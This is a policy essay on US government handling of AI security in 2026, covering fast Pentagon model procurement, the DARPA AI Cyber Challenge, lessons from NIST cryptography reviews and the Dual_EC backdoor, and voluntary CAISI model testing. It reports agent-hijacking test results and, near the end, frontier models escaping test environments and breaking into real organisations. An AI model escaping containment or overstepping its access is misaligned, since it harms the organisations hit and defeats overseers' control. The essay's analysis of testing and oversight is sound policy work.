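The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has set the most ambitious target. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready for use within 30 days of public release. The memo makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for models. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and it encourages parts of the department to accept one another's security approvals.

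An ordinary purchase takes far longer than thirty days, so the target makes sense only if the department already has a contract, the money and an approved system, and the supplier is just replacing one model with another. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is such a system. According to Lawfare, it is open to all Pentagon staff and started with Google's Gemini. The January memo cites three million potential users.

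The target does address a real problem. If a company releases a new model every 60 days, an agency that takes 30 days to install each one has the newest model half the time. An agency that takes 90 days never has it, because the company releases the next model 30 days before the agency finishes installing the previous one.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how often it meets the target. The memo requires monthly internal reports on how fast seven leading AI projects deploy their systems, so the Pentagon should have some of the data. In November 2026 it renamed the office responsible the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

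Security testing has to fit into the same 30 days as installation. The memo accepts this trade-off, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. An older model isn't necessarily safer, since a newer one may resist some attacks better. But a new model can behave differently from the one the department tested, and the difference matters more if the model can act by itself.

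The department could reduce the risk by updating in stages. After a week of tests, it might let staff use a new model to draft routine documents, but wait several months before letting it change settings on a military network. The 30-day aim is the same for both uses.

### Research grants and the AI Cyber Challenge

Research funding has similar delays. The National Science Foundation, a major federal funder of university computer science, has long aimed to tell most applicants within about six months whether they are likely to get a grant. Outside experts review the proposals, which guards against favouritism and weak science. If a researcher spends three months writing a proposal, waits six for an answer and needs another six for paperwork and hiring a student, the work begins 15 months after the idea, and a three-year project ends more than four years after the idea. That can be fine for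 research on why language models confuse instructions with data, but it is too slow for a study of one company's current model.

A prize can shorten the wait because the funder pays for results and doesn't have to choose the best proposal in advance. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used this method for the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 with $30.5 million in prizes. Teams had to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, and Microsoft and a branch of the Linux Foundation provided experts.

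Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the contest from its records, the teams' code and interviews. The organisers accepted 42 entries and chose seven finalists after a semi-final in 2024. In the final, each system worked unaided for about 143 hours on 53 tasks based on real software, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, and wrote most of them for the contest so that the models could not recall the answers from their training data.

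A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed, usually with an input that crashed the program. It earned up to six for a repair that removed the flaw without breaking the program's normal functions. Faster answers scored higher, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score. The organisers wanted the points to reflect how much of a developer's time each answer would save or waste.

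Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, teams found 37%. The final's totals combine seven systems, so an agency that used just one should have expected less, though today's models are better than those of mid-2025.

DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, repair, assessment of a bug report or set of linked findings as one task, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw, so the cost per flaw was much higher. The finalists spent $359,000 altogether on computing and models, which comes to about $6,600 for each planted flaw found and $8,300 for each one repaired. A single system would probably cost less per flaw because it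 would not duplicate the work of six others. None of these figures includes the prizes or the two years of development.

The repairs also need checking. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 84% of the winning team's repairs were correct, and 79% of the runner-up's, but two other teams managed only 32% and 23%. Some of the faulty repairs removed the crash but left the underlying flaw, and others changed how the program worked. The researchers also gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Experts read its repairs that had passed every automatic test and found that 38% were wrong.

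Ordinary engineering problems affected the scores more than the quality of the AI did. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled two teams' systems. A system that applied fairly basic methods reliably could have finished in the top three. Several of the study's authors work at Georgia Tech, which helped to build the winning system, so they may be inclined to value the reliability that distinguished it. But two strong early contenders largely stopped scoring partway through, which supports their conclusion.

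Since the contest, the tools have been more useful than many research prototypes. All seven teams published their code, and DARPA and its health counterpart set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Woeste separately reports in *Hack to the Future* that one tool, FuzzingBrain, found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that maintainers had confirmed 43 of the flaws and fixed 36.

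However, the original teams did nearly all of this work. Zhang and colleagues note that the systems ran on large cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per task, resources that a volunteer maintaining a small program is unlikely to have. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts two of the contest's projects and wants to make them easier to use. Woeste's organisation helps by checking reports before they reach maintainers, who already receive many worthless ones.

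The contest took two years, the same length as the sprints planned for the NIST–MITRE centres. But DARPA could measure the share of planted flaws that teams had found, because it knew how many it had planted. Prizes work best when success is this easy to measure. They also favour teams that can afford to work before they are paid, although DARPA reduced that problem by creating a separate track for small businesses and providing free computing in the final.

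### Competition and dependence on suppliers

The usual objection to faster purchasing is that the government will give more work to companies it already knows. GAO's figures offer less support for this than they first seem to. Ten recipients received 57% of the Pentagon's spending through other transactions from 2021 to 2024, but four of them manage consortia and pass most of the money on to members. The other six, including Lockheed Martin and Microsoft, received about 18% of the total.

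It is also hard to tell whether newcomers benefit. About 94% of the money went to agreements in which a "nontraditional" company played a significant part, but the Pentagon doesn't know how much those companies received. The label covers Microsoft, so it doesn't reliably identify companies that need help winning Pentagon work.

Allowing an agency to order production without a second competition saves time but can leave the government dependent on one supplier. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. After technical problems and delays, the Army reduced the programme and planned a new competition. It had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025, so it avoided most of the possible cost but still lost several years.

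The 30-day aim could create a similar dependence in AI. A supplier whose models already run on the Pentagon's systems can meet the deadline far more easily than a newcomer that still needs a contract and security approval. To limit this dependence, the January memo requires open, modular systems, so that another company can replace one part without the original supplier's help. That would make it easier to change models, though staff would still have to test the new one and adapt their work to it.

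Some "other transaction" agreements also let the company end the deal without the government's consent, which ordinary contracts generally don't. This is tolerable for a prototype but would be much worse for a model that a military command used every day.

### From prototype to wide use

Buying prototypes quickly achieves little if nobody uses them. The Pentagon used other transactions to commit over $16 billion to prototypes in fiscal year 2024, but only $2 billion to production. Many prototypes move to ordinary contracts, so the difference doesn't mean that most failed. Ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO studied had made that move or planned to, largely because officials wanted better information about costs and more protection for the government.

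The Pentagon can't say how many prototypes succeed. GAO found 48 awards listed in the Pentagon's report to Congress for 2023 as ordinary production contracts that had followed a prototype agreement, but only seven of them met that description. GAO recommended a proper system for tracking such contracts, and the Pentagon agreed. Until it has one, neither supporters nor critics of other transactions can prove much about how well they work.

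The individual cases are not encouraging. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report* describes a review of seven weapon programmes that had used a faster development route. None was ready for production or use in the field. The Pentagon's new system for background checks is a software project, so it is closer to the purchase of an AI tool. The Pentagon used an other transaction to start building it in 2018 and planned full deployment for 2019. It awarded a production agreement only in 2021, and by April 2025 it had committed $324 million to the programme, which GAO found still lacked a reliable schedule.

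Reformers can fairly reply that the type of agreement did not cause these failures. Pentagon officials told GAO that even a well-written agreement can't make up for a badly planned purchase. The Army cancelled one new howitzer at the prototype stage because its gun could not withstand repeated firing. The cancellation was a poor result, but finding such a fault in a few prototypes is much cheaper than finding it in hundreds of finished guns.

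Lack of staff is a harder problem for faster purchasing. GAO's latest assessment found that 40 of 48 weapon programmes had workforce problems and 37 had lost staff, according to MeriTalk. In the first half of 2025, more than 48,000 Pentagon employees, over 6% of the workforce, received approval to leave under a resignation programme. Experienced staff matter more for an other transaction because officials have to know which protections to ask for, whereas an ordinary contract contains standard protections even if an inexperienced official prepares it.

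## The case for slow and open review

Many cryptographers value long reviews because in 2022 researchers used ordinary computers to break two cryptographic schemes that NIST had been reviewing for more than four years. If NIST had finished sooner, it might have told the whole federal government to use one of them. Supporters of faster standards and purchasing mostly treat review time as a drawback.

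Defenders of delay argue that outside scrutiny finds errors the drafters missed, that people trust a standard more if they can see how it was made, and that companies invest in following rules only if they expect the rules to last. The investment argument is the hardest to test. It is convincing for equipment that stays in use for decades. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a National Security Agency (NSA) warning that buying systems without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement. But AI developers have invested enormous sums without settled security standards, so software companies seem to need stability less. NIST's record in cryptography provides better evidence on scrutiny and trust.

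### The post-quantum competition

Secure websites rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. It also lets a software company sign an update so that customers can check who made it. The usual schemes, such as RSA, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that researchers expect to be hard for quantum computers too.

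NIST asked for proposals for post-quantum cryptography schemes in December 2016. It received 82 and accepted 69 for the first round. The teams had to publish their designs, and anyone could attack the designs and post the results on a public mailing list. NIST cut the field to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four schemes to standardise and kept four others for a further round. It published the first three standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months after the call, which is long enough for a quantity that doubles every nine months to grow about 1,200-fold.

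The long review put more data at risk each year, since adversaries, according to the NSA, are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they have the means. But it also gave NIST time to learn that Rainbow and SIKE were insecure before standardising either.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a digital signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists by 2022. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations, and its secret key includes a hidden family of inputs that make them all equal zero. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens (2022) found that a random guess reduces the equations to a much smaller set, and that about one guess in 15 reveals part of the secret. Testing one guess took three hours and 32 minutes on a laptop, so an attack takes 53 hours on average.

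Those figures are for the smallest version from the competition's second round. The Rainbow team had since enlarged it slightly, and Beullens estimated that breaking the new version would take 256 times as much work. That is about 19 months on one such laptop, or a day on 565 of them, which a criminal gang or a government could afford.

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, was broken even faster. Its secret is a path between two elliptic curves, and the users also publish some extra points so that the exchange works. Castryck and Decru, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, combined these points with a theorem from 1997 to check guesses about the path one small part at a time. If a path has 100 steps with three choices at each, an attacker who has to guess all of it at once faces 3^100 possibilities, but one who can check each step separately needs at most 300 tests.

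Doge Protocol (2022) shared news of the attack on NIST's public mailing list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* on 30 July 2022, 25 days after NIST had moved SIKE into the fourth round. The first version of the attack used a single core of an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, according to Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*. Intel launched that server processor in 2013. Better software soon made the attack several times faster. The first timings below come from the mailing list and Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022), and the later ones come from Castryck and Decru's revised paper.

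| Version of SIKE | Intended NIST security level | First timing | Revised timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 (lowest) | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | about 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | about 8 hours | 55 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 (highest) | about 20 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

Finding these flaws took motivated researchers as well as time. Beullens notes that research on attacking Rainbow seemed to have settled down after 2008, until NIST's competition gave people a reason to try again. A draft that sits on a website for ten years gets little review if few people read it.

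### What early standards would have meant

If NIST had allowed three years, the upper end of the usual ISO/IEC timetable, it would have finished in December 2019, when Rainbow and SIKE were both still in the competition and nobody knew how to break either. It might still have chosen well, since all four schemes it picked in 2022 were already available. But it might also have chosen Rainbow, which had very short signatures and which NIST made a finalist seven months later.

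If Rainbow had become a standard, organisations that relied on it alone would have replaced RSA, which ordinary computers can't break at the recommended key sizes, with a scheme they can break. IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* lists what an attacker could do by breaking today's signature schemes: impersonate people in messaging apps, serve fake web pages and send out malicious software updates. Breaking Rainbow would have allowed the same attacks. NIST could have withdrawn the standard, but devices with the signature check built into their chips might have needed replacing.

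If SIKE had been adopted early, anyone who had recorded messages protected only by SIKE could now read them, and no update could undo that. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an established scheme, so an attacker would have had to break both. This combination, called a hybrid, is a way to adopt a new scheme before its review is over.

Luck also played a part. The theorem behind the SIKE attack was already 14 years old when SIKE's underlying method appeared in 2011, and nobody connected the two for another 11 years. If the connection had taken 15 years, even NIST's long competition would have missed the flaw. Partly for this reason, NIST has chosen schemes that depend on several different kinds of mathematics.

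### The random-number generator with a suspected back door

The case of Dual_EC_DRBG reflects less well on NIST. It was one of four random-number generators in a standard that NIST published in 2006, and the NSA had promoted it. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator multiplies Q by a secret number, *s*, and releases most of the result as output. It then multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number.

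Now suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. After seeing some output, this person can try the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits and recover the point *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *s*P, which yields the next secret number. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*, but nobody outside the NSA could rule out that someone did, because the standard did not explain how the agency had chosen the points. That November, the security specialist Bruce Schneier publicly advised against using the generator. NIST kept it in the standard, which included an optional method for users to generate their own points.

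In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to weaken commercial encryption. The New York Times linked the programme to this generator. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the generator from a draft in April 2014 and from the final text in June 2015, nearly eight years after the warning. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adding a back door.

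Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew *d*, but the design was dangerous whatever the agency intended. In December 2015 the networking company Juniper disclosed that somebody had tampered with its firewall code, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another point. An intruder who knew the matching *d* could then decrypt customers' traffic.

This case partly contradicts the argument for slowness. Open scrutiny worked, since outsiders found the problem within about a year, but NIST did not act on their finding. Taking years to publish a standard can prevent mistakes, but any that get through last longer if withdrawing the standard is also slow.

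### A powerful partner inside a standards body

NIST asked a panel of outside experts to examine what had gone wrong. In 2014 the panel advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST then rewrote its procedures and published the final version in 2016. It committed to openness, a balance of interests, and more clarity about the NSA's role. Federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and NIST has good reason to do so because the agency employs some of the world's best codebreakers.

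The post-quantum competition was a clear improvement. Outside teams supplied the designs, critics attacked them in public and NIST explained its choices after each round. Even so, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein sued NIST in 2022 for records of the NSA's involvement. Distrust had already affected another standard in 2018, when ISO delegates rejected two ciphers designed by the NSA after experts from several countries cited the agency's past conduct. Losing trust may therefore slow a standards body down, because people examine its later proposals with more suspicion.

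A powerful partner is dangerous because it knows things the other participants can't check. In AI this could be an intelligence agency or a developer that has studied its own model for months. This problem is harder to recognise than the ordinary conflict of interest of a vendor that wants to sell products. A useful rule is to require a reason for every unexplained choice. If NIST had insisted on generating P and Q by a public procedure that anyone could repeat, it would have removed the suspicion with almost no effort. Likewise, a developer that proposes a list of attacks for testing AI agents should have to explain how it chose them and which ones it left out.

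### Whether AI shortens the review

AI has begun to find flaws that human reviewers missed in candidate standards. In 2022 NIST asked for further signature schemes, and one of them, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work by a factor of 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so the cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), thinks it is now very unlikely to become a standard.

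Checking an attack can take longer than finding one. The HAWK attack was easy to verify, because anyone can run the code on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. The same model also improved an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, the standard cipher. That attack takes far too much computation to run, so people have to check the mathematics instead. The model found it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green regards such checking as the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing plausible but wrong results than correct ones. Machine-checked proofs help, though an expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the real problem.

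AI can also examine designs that attract few human readers. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, describes a benchmark on which models found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a scheme that left the post-quantum competition after its first round. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had agents test published constructions, and a researcher then judged the evidence. Eight constructions failed at their stated settings or did not meet their claims. If designers ran such checks before submitting a scheme, reviewers could spend their time on subtler problems.

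Results are much harder to interpret when a model finds nothing. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, the model reported nothing easy to find, and it made progress only after a researcher repeatedly urged it to look for new ideas. When an AI review finds no attack, the model may just have given up early. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of outside cryptographers, therefore wants AI developers to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

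The group's work shows how quickly experts can respond. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic shared new results with several members about lattices, the regular grids of points behind two of NIST's first three post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared two weeks later. The results include a quantum attack whose running time grows much more slowly than expected as one dimension of the lattice, *n*, increases. NIST's standards keep *n* fixed at 256 and add security in another way, so they don't lose strength directly. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, making it vastly less efficient than the best attacks already known. The group recommended continuing the move to these standards, but urged NIST to prioritise standardising more alternatives. NIST (2026) said on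 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, and called for a faster transition and an urgent re-evaluation of projections.

This rapid assessment was possible because Anthropic shared its mathematics. On 2 December, American security agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptographic systems in use, though the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses but said they would not publish the methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

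Secrecy is defensible while people replace the affected systems. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) write in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the usual practice in computer security is to tell the maker about a flaw first and the public after a delay. They also point out that an attacker may independently find a flaw that nobody has published. If companies never publish, outside researchers can't check the findings or learn to avoid the same mistakes.

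AI has shortened the search for some flaws more than the whole review. It also gives reviewers a reason to test standards again after publication, because a scheme that resisted every model available in 2024 may not resist those of 2026.

### How far the comparison with AI systems reaches

A cipher stays fixed while people study it. AES has not changed since 2001, so each year of failed attacks adds to the evidence that it is secure. But a developer may replace the model inside an AI product every three months, and change its instructions and tools in between. At that rate, the product would go through eight models during a two-year review, and the reviewers could not assume their findings still applied.

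Slow review is more useful for the parts of AI security that change less, such as how to limit an agent's permissions, record its actions or measure how often an attack succeeds. Hall and colleagues note that ordinary computer systems are also too complex to describe completely. Security researchers deal with this by stating which attackers a system should withstand and which it need not. NIST could review such a statement for an e-mail agent without starting again whenever a developer changes the model.

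Openness also causes a problem in AI testing that it doesn't cause for ciphers. If a testing body publishes its test attacks, a developer can train a model to resist those particular attacks, and the model can pass without being much safer. The testing body could publish its method and some examples, and keep the remaining tests secret until it has replaced them.

A bigger difference is that companies installing AI agents have no older standard to fall back on, and most won't postpone the purchase until NIST has finished. During the post-quantum competition, people still had RSA, which was secure against every computer that existed.

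Suppose 100 companies a year suffer break-ins through their AI agents, and imperfect guidance would prevent 40 of these but cause five others through its own mistakes. Waiting two years for a better text would mean 70 more break-ins than publishing at once. But the guidance could cause far more than five break-ins if thousands of companies copy the same mistake, because an attacker who discovers it can use it against all of them. Publishing quickly is therefore safest for advice that is easy to reverse, such as a software setting. More review is worthwhile before companies build something into a chip or rely on it to protect secrets for decades.

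### Provisional guidance with a review date

NIST could compromise by publishing provisional guidance quickly and reviewing it on a fixed schedule. It already releases early drafts, including its zero drafts, but users have little way to judge how far to rely on them. In provisional guidance, NIST could state which recommendations are supported by evidence from real attacks, which are only sensible guesses, and when it will review them. For AI agents, a review every six months might be reasonable.

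The main danger is that provisional guidance becomes permanent. Agencies copy it into contracts, suppliers build products around it, and NIST's staff move on to the next document. NIST called its AI Risk Management Framework a living document, then did not revise the main text for nearly four years. An expiry date would put pressure on NIST to act, but if it missed the date because of a shutdown or a lack of staff, users would have no guidance. It would be better to keep an overdue text available with a prominent warning that its review is late.

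Reviews also take staff time. If NIST had ten such documents and reviewed each one twice a year, with each review taking one person six weeks, the work would total 120 weeks a year, more than two full-time jobs. Some small companies might ignore the guidance until it was final, which would defeat the purpose of publishing early.

A fixed schedule can still be too slow for a serious flaw. NIST could promise a written answer within perhaps 30 days whenever somebody publishes a working attack or a credible account of a back door. NIST could reject the criticism, but it would have to publish its reasons. If this rule had existed in 2007, NIST would have had to explain where P and Q came from or admit that it did not know.

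Users need to be able to act on a review's findings. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace a single scheme. The equivalent for an AI agent is to keep its permission checks in software separate from the model, so that a company can tighten them the same day without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

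## The case for binding rules and mandatory testing

Companies could ignore NIST's guidance even if NIST published a provisional version immediately and reviewed it every six months. People who want binding rules see this as the main weakness of joint work between government and industry. They argue that companies cooperate only while it suits them, and that the public most needs their cooperation when it is against their interests. They want Congress to require developers of the most advanced AI to meet security standards and submit their models to independent tests.

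The argument for mandatory testing is that developers bear only part of the damage their models cause, so they may test too little. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $30 million in lost sales and prevent $100 million of expected damage, of which $90 million would fall on other people. Testing would save the developer only $10 million, so it releases the model, even though testing would have left everyone together $70 million better off. Liability law can make the developer pay for some of the damage to others, but the victims first have to find out who harmed them and prove it.

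Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that delays a release alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage, which may be why part of the industry wants one. In August 2026, Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that more than 1,300 senior technology staff had asked the government for tools to help slow AI development, and that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI supported the request.

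### The testing agreements

CAISI, NIST's centre for advanced AI, has no legal right to test a company's unreleased model, so it relies on agreements. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding that give the institute access to major new models before and after public release and provide for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements are not legally binding.

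In May 2026 the centre signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson described them as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then see what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

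NIST did not announce any terms for ending these agreements. If they work like the 2024 memoranda, either side can end them, and a developer can withhold a particular model without breaking the law.

Within days, the White House had NIST delete the announcement of the new agreements because it would conflict with a planned executive order, according to Gold's sources. President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, on the law firm blog Alston Privacy, explains that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval.

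The government was expected to get access to models up to 30 days before release, but only the participating companies were to see the detailed rules, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Two months later, Democrats in Congress were still pressing the White House about the rules, Gold reported in Semafor's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). Secrecy about test questions is easy to defend, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know which models the government reviews or what happens when one does badly.

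### What the tests have found, and how soon

In January 2025 the centre published one of its most useful studies, on agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The testers attacked agents that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then about three months old. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same in both cases, so the 11% figure was mainly due to the weakness of the old attacks.

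In September 2025 the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. The newest model in that evaluation was about six weeks old. In May 2026 the centre published another evaluation, of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

The centre was faster still with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It published a joint preliminary assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute the same month. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, quotes the assessment's finding that safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting offensive cyber operations (Khanna 2026). The time from release to published findings fell from about three months to less than one, although a preliminary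 assessment of cyber risks is a smaller job than inventing new attacks.

The centre can test these Chinese models without the developer's permission because anyone can download them. It needs permission to test most leading American models, and the public has learned much less about those results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House that month to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). The ban was not total, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July, but Khanna complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

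Transformer also compared the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their newest models. The documents listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. The centre may have reported vulnerabilities privately, but customers and Congress can't tell whether it did.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST introduced a testing platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models' performance in selected areas using data that is not available elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Unpublished data matters because developers train models on much of the public internet, including many published tests and their answers.

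Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can work out 60 of them. If the model has also memorised the answers to half of the other 40, it scores 80. On new questions of the same difficulty, it would score about 60. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a developer may not know that the test was in the training data.

If NIST keeps its test questions secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the official answers are right. A developer may still be able to record the questions if NIST sends them to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Mandatory testing would make this more tempting, since a bad result could keep a product off the market. NIST would need a steady supply of new questions, and perhaps a way to run the model on its own computers.

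### How cooperation can break down

The British institute's experience shows how fragile voluntary access is. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the institute might not get to test the two companies' next models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Straits Times article relaying a Telegraph report, said the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release, but had reversed that decision by 11 October. The institute lost and regained its access within weeks without any change in the law.

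In this case the pressure came from a government, not from a company's commercial interests. A statute could protect the American centre from both kinds of pressure by giving it a right to test models and a duty to publish what it safely can. It has little protection now. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In November, the Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

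The government has also used compulsion without a law requiring testing. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, over concerns that people could bypass their safeguards. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners. Both companies objected and later released the models widely. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the withdrawal, according to Transformer, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

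This weakens the claim that voluntary agreements spare companies from government orders. In August, a group of senators argued that rigorous and predictable model evaluation requires a statute, so that companies and their customers know the rules (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Even the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, suggested that Congress should take over from the secret framework. It also asked whether a developer would still be liable for damage if the government had approved its model based on a false safety claim.

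### The October guidance and the victims of incidents

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and broke into the systems of real organisations. The government responded in October with voluntary joint guidance from CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps infrastructure operators defend themselves. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the guidance encourages developers of advanced AI to work with independent auditors.

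Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's advice leaves the victims of rogue agents dangerously exposed. The same criticism applies to the rest of the voluntary system. A hospital that a runaway model breaks into has no agreement with the developer and takes no part in the developer's meetings with NIST. It might be able to sue, but voluntary guidance can't give it a right to a prompt warning or to help with repairs. A binding rule could, for example, require a developer to tell affected organisations within 24 hours of discovering a break-in.

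### What supporters of binding rules are asking for

The summer's incidents also led to more demands for legislation. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)). The coalition wanted the government, not the companies, to set enforceable safety standards and require independent audits. It also asked Congress to let states pass stricter rules. It acknowledged that companies had made progress on transparency, but said that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

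In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed principles for a law. Her principles include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

Six days later Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Senate's armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the White House together. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* summarises their letter. They wanted NIST to write standards for advanced AI faster, and CAISSI to have enough money and experts to keep up. They also wanted CAISSI, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, with qualified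 private testers adding capacity. These requests concern the government's ability to test rather than its power to compel, which may explain why a Republican could sign them.

The senators noted that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That number covers everything from escapes to "other unexpected actions", and many of the incidents may have been harmless.

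The escapes are good evidence that developers' own precautions were inadequate, but weaker evidence for mandatory tests before release. They happened while companies were still testing their models, so a mandatory test just before release would have come too late. Preventing such escapes would require rules about how developers run their laboratories, or an outside test before a company uses a powerful model internally. The coalition recognises this in its letter and asks for more examination before both internal and external use.

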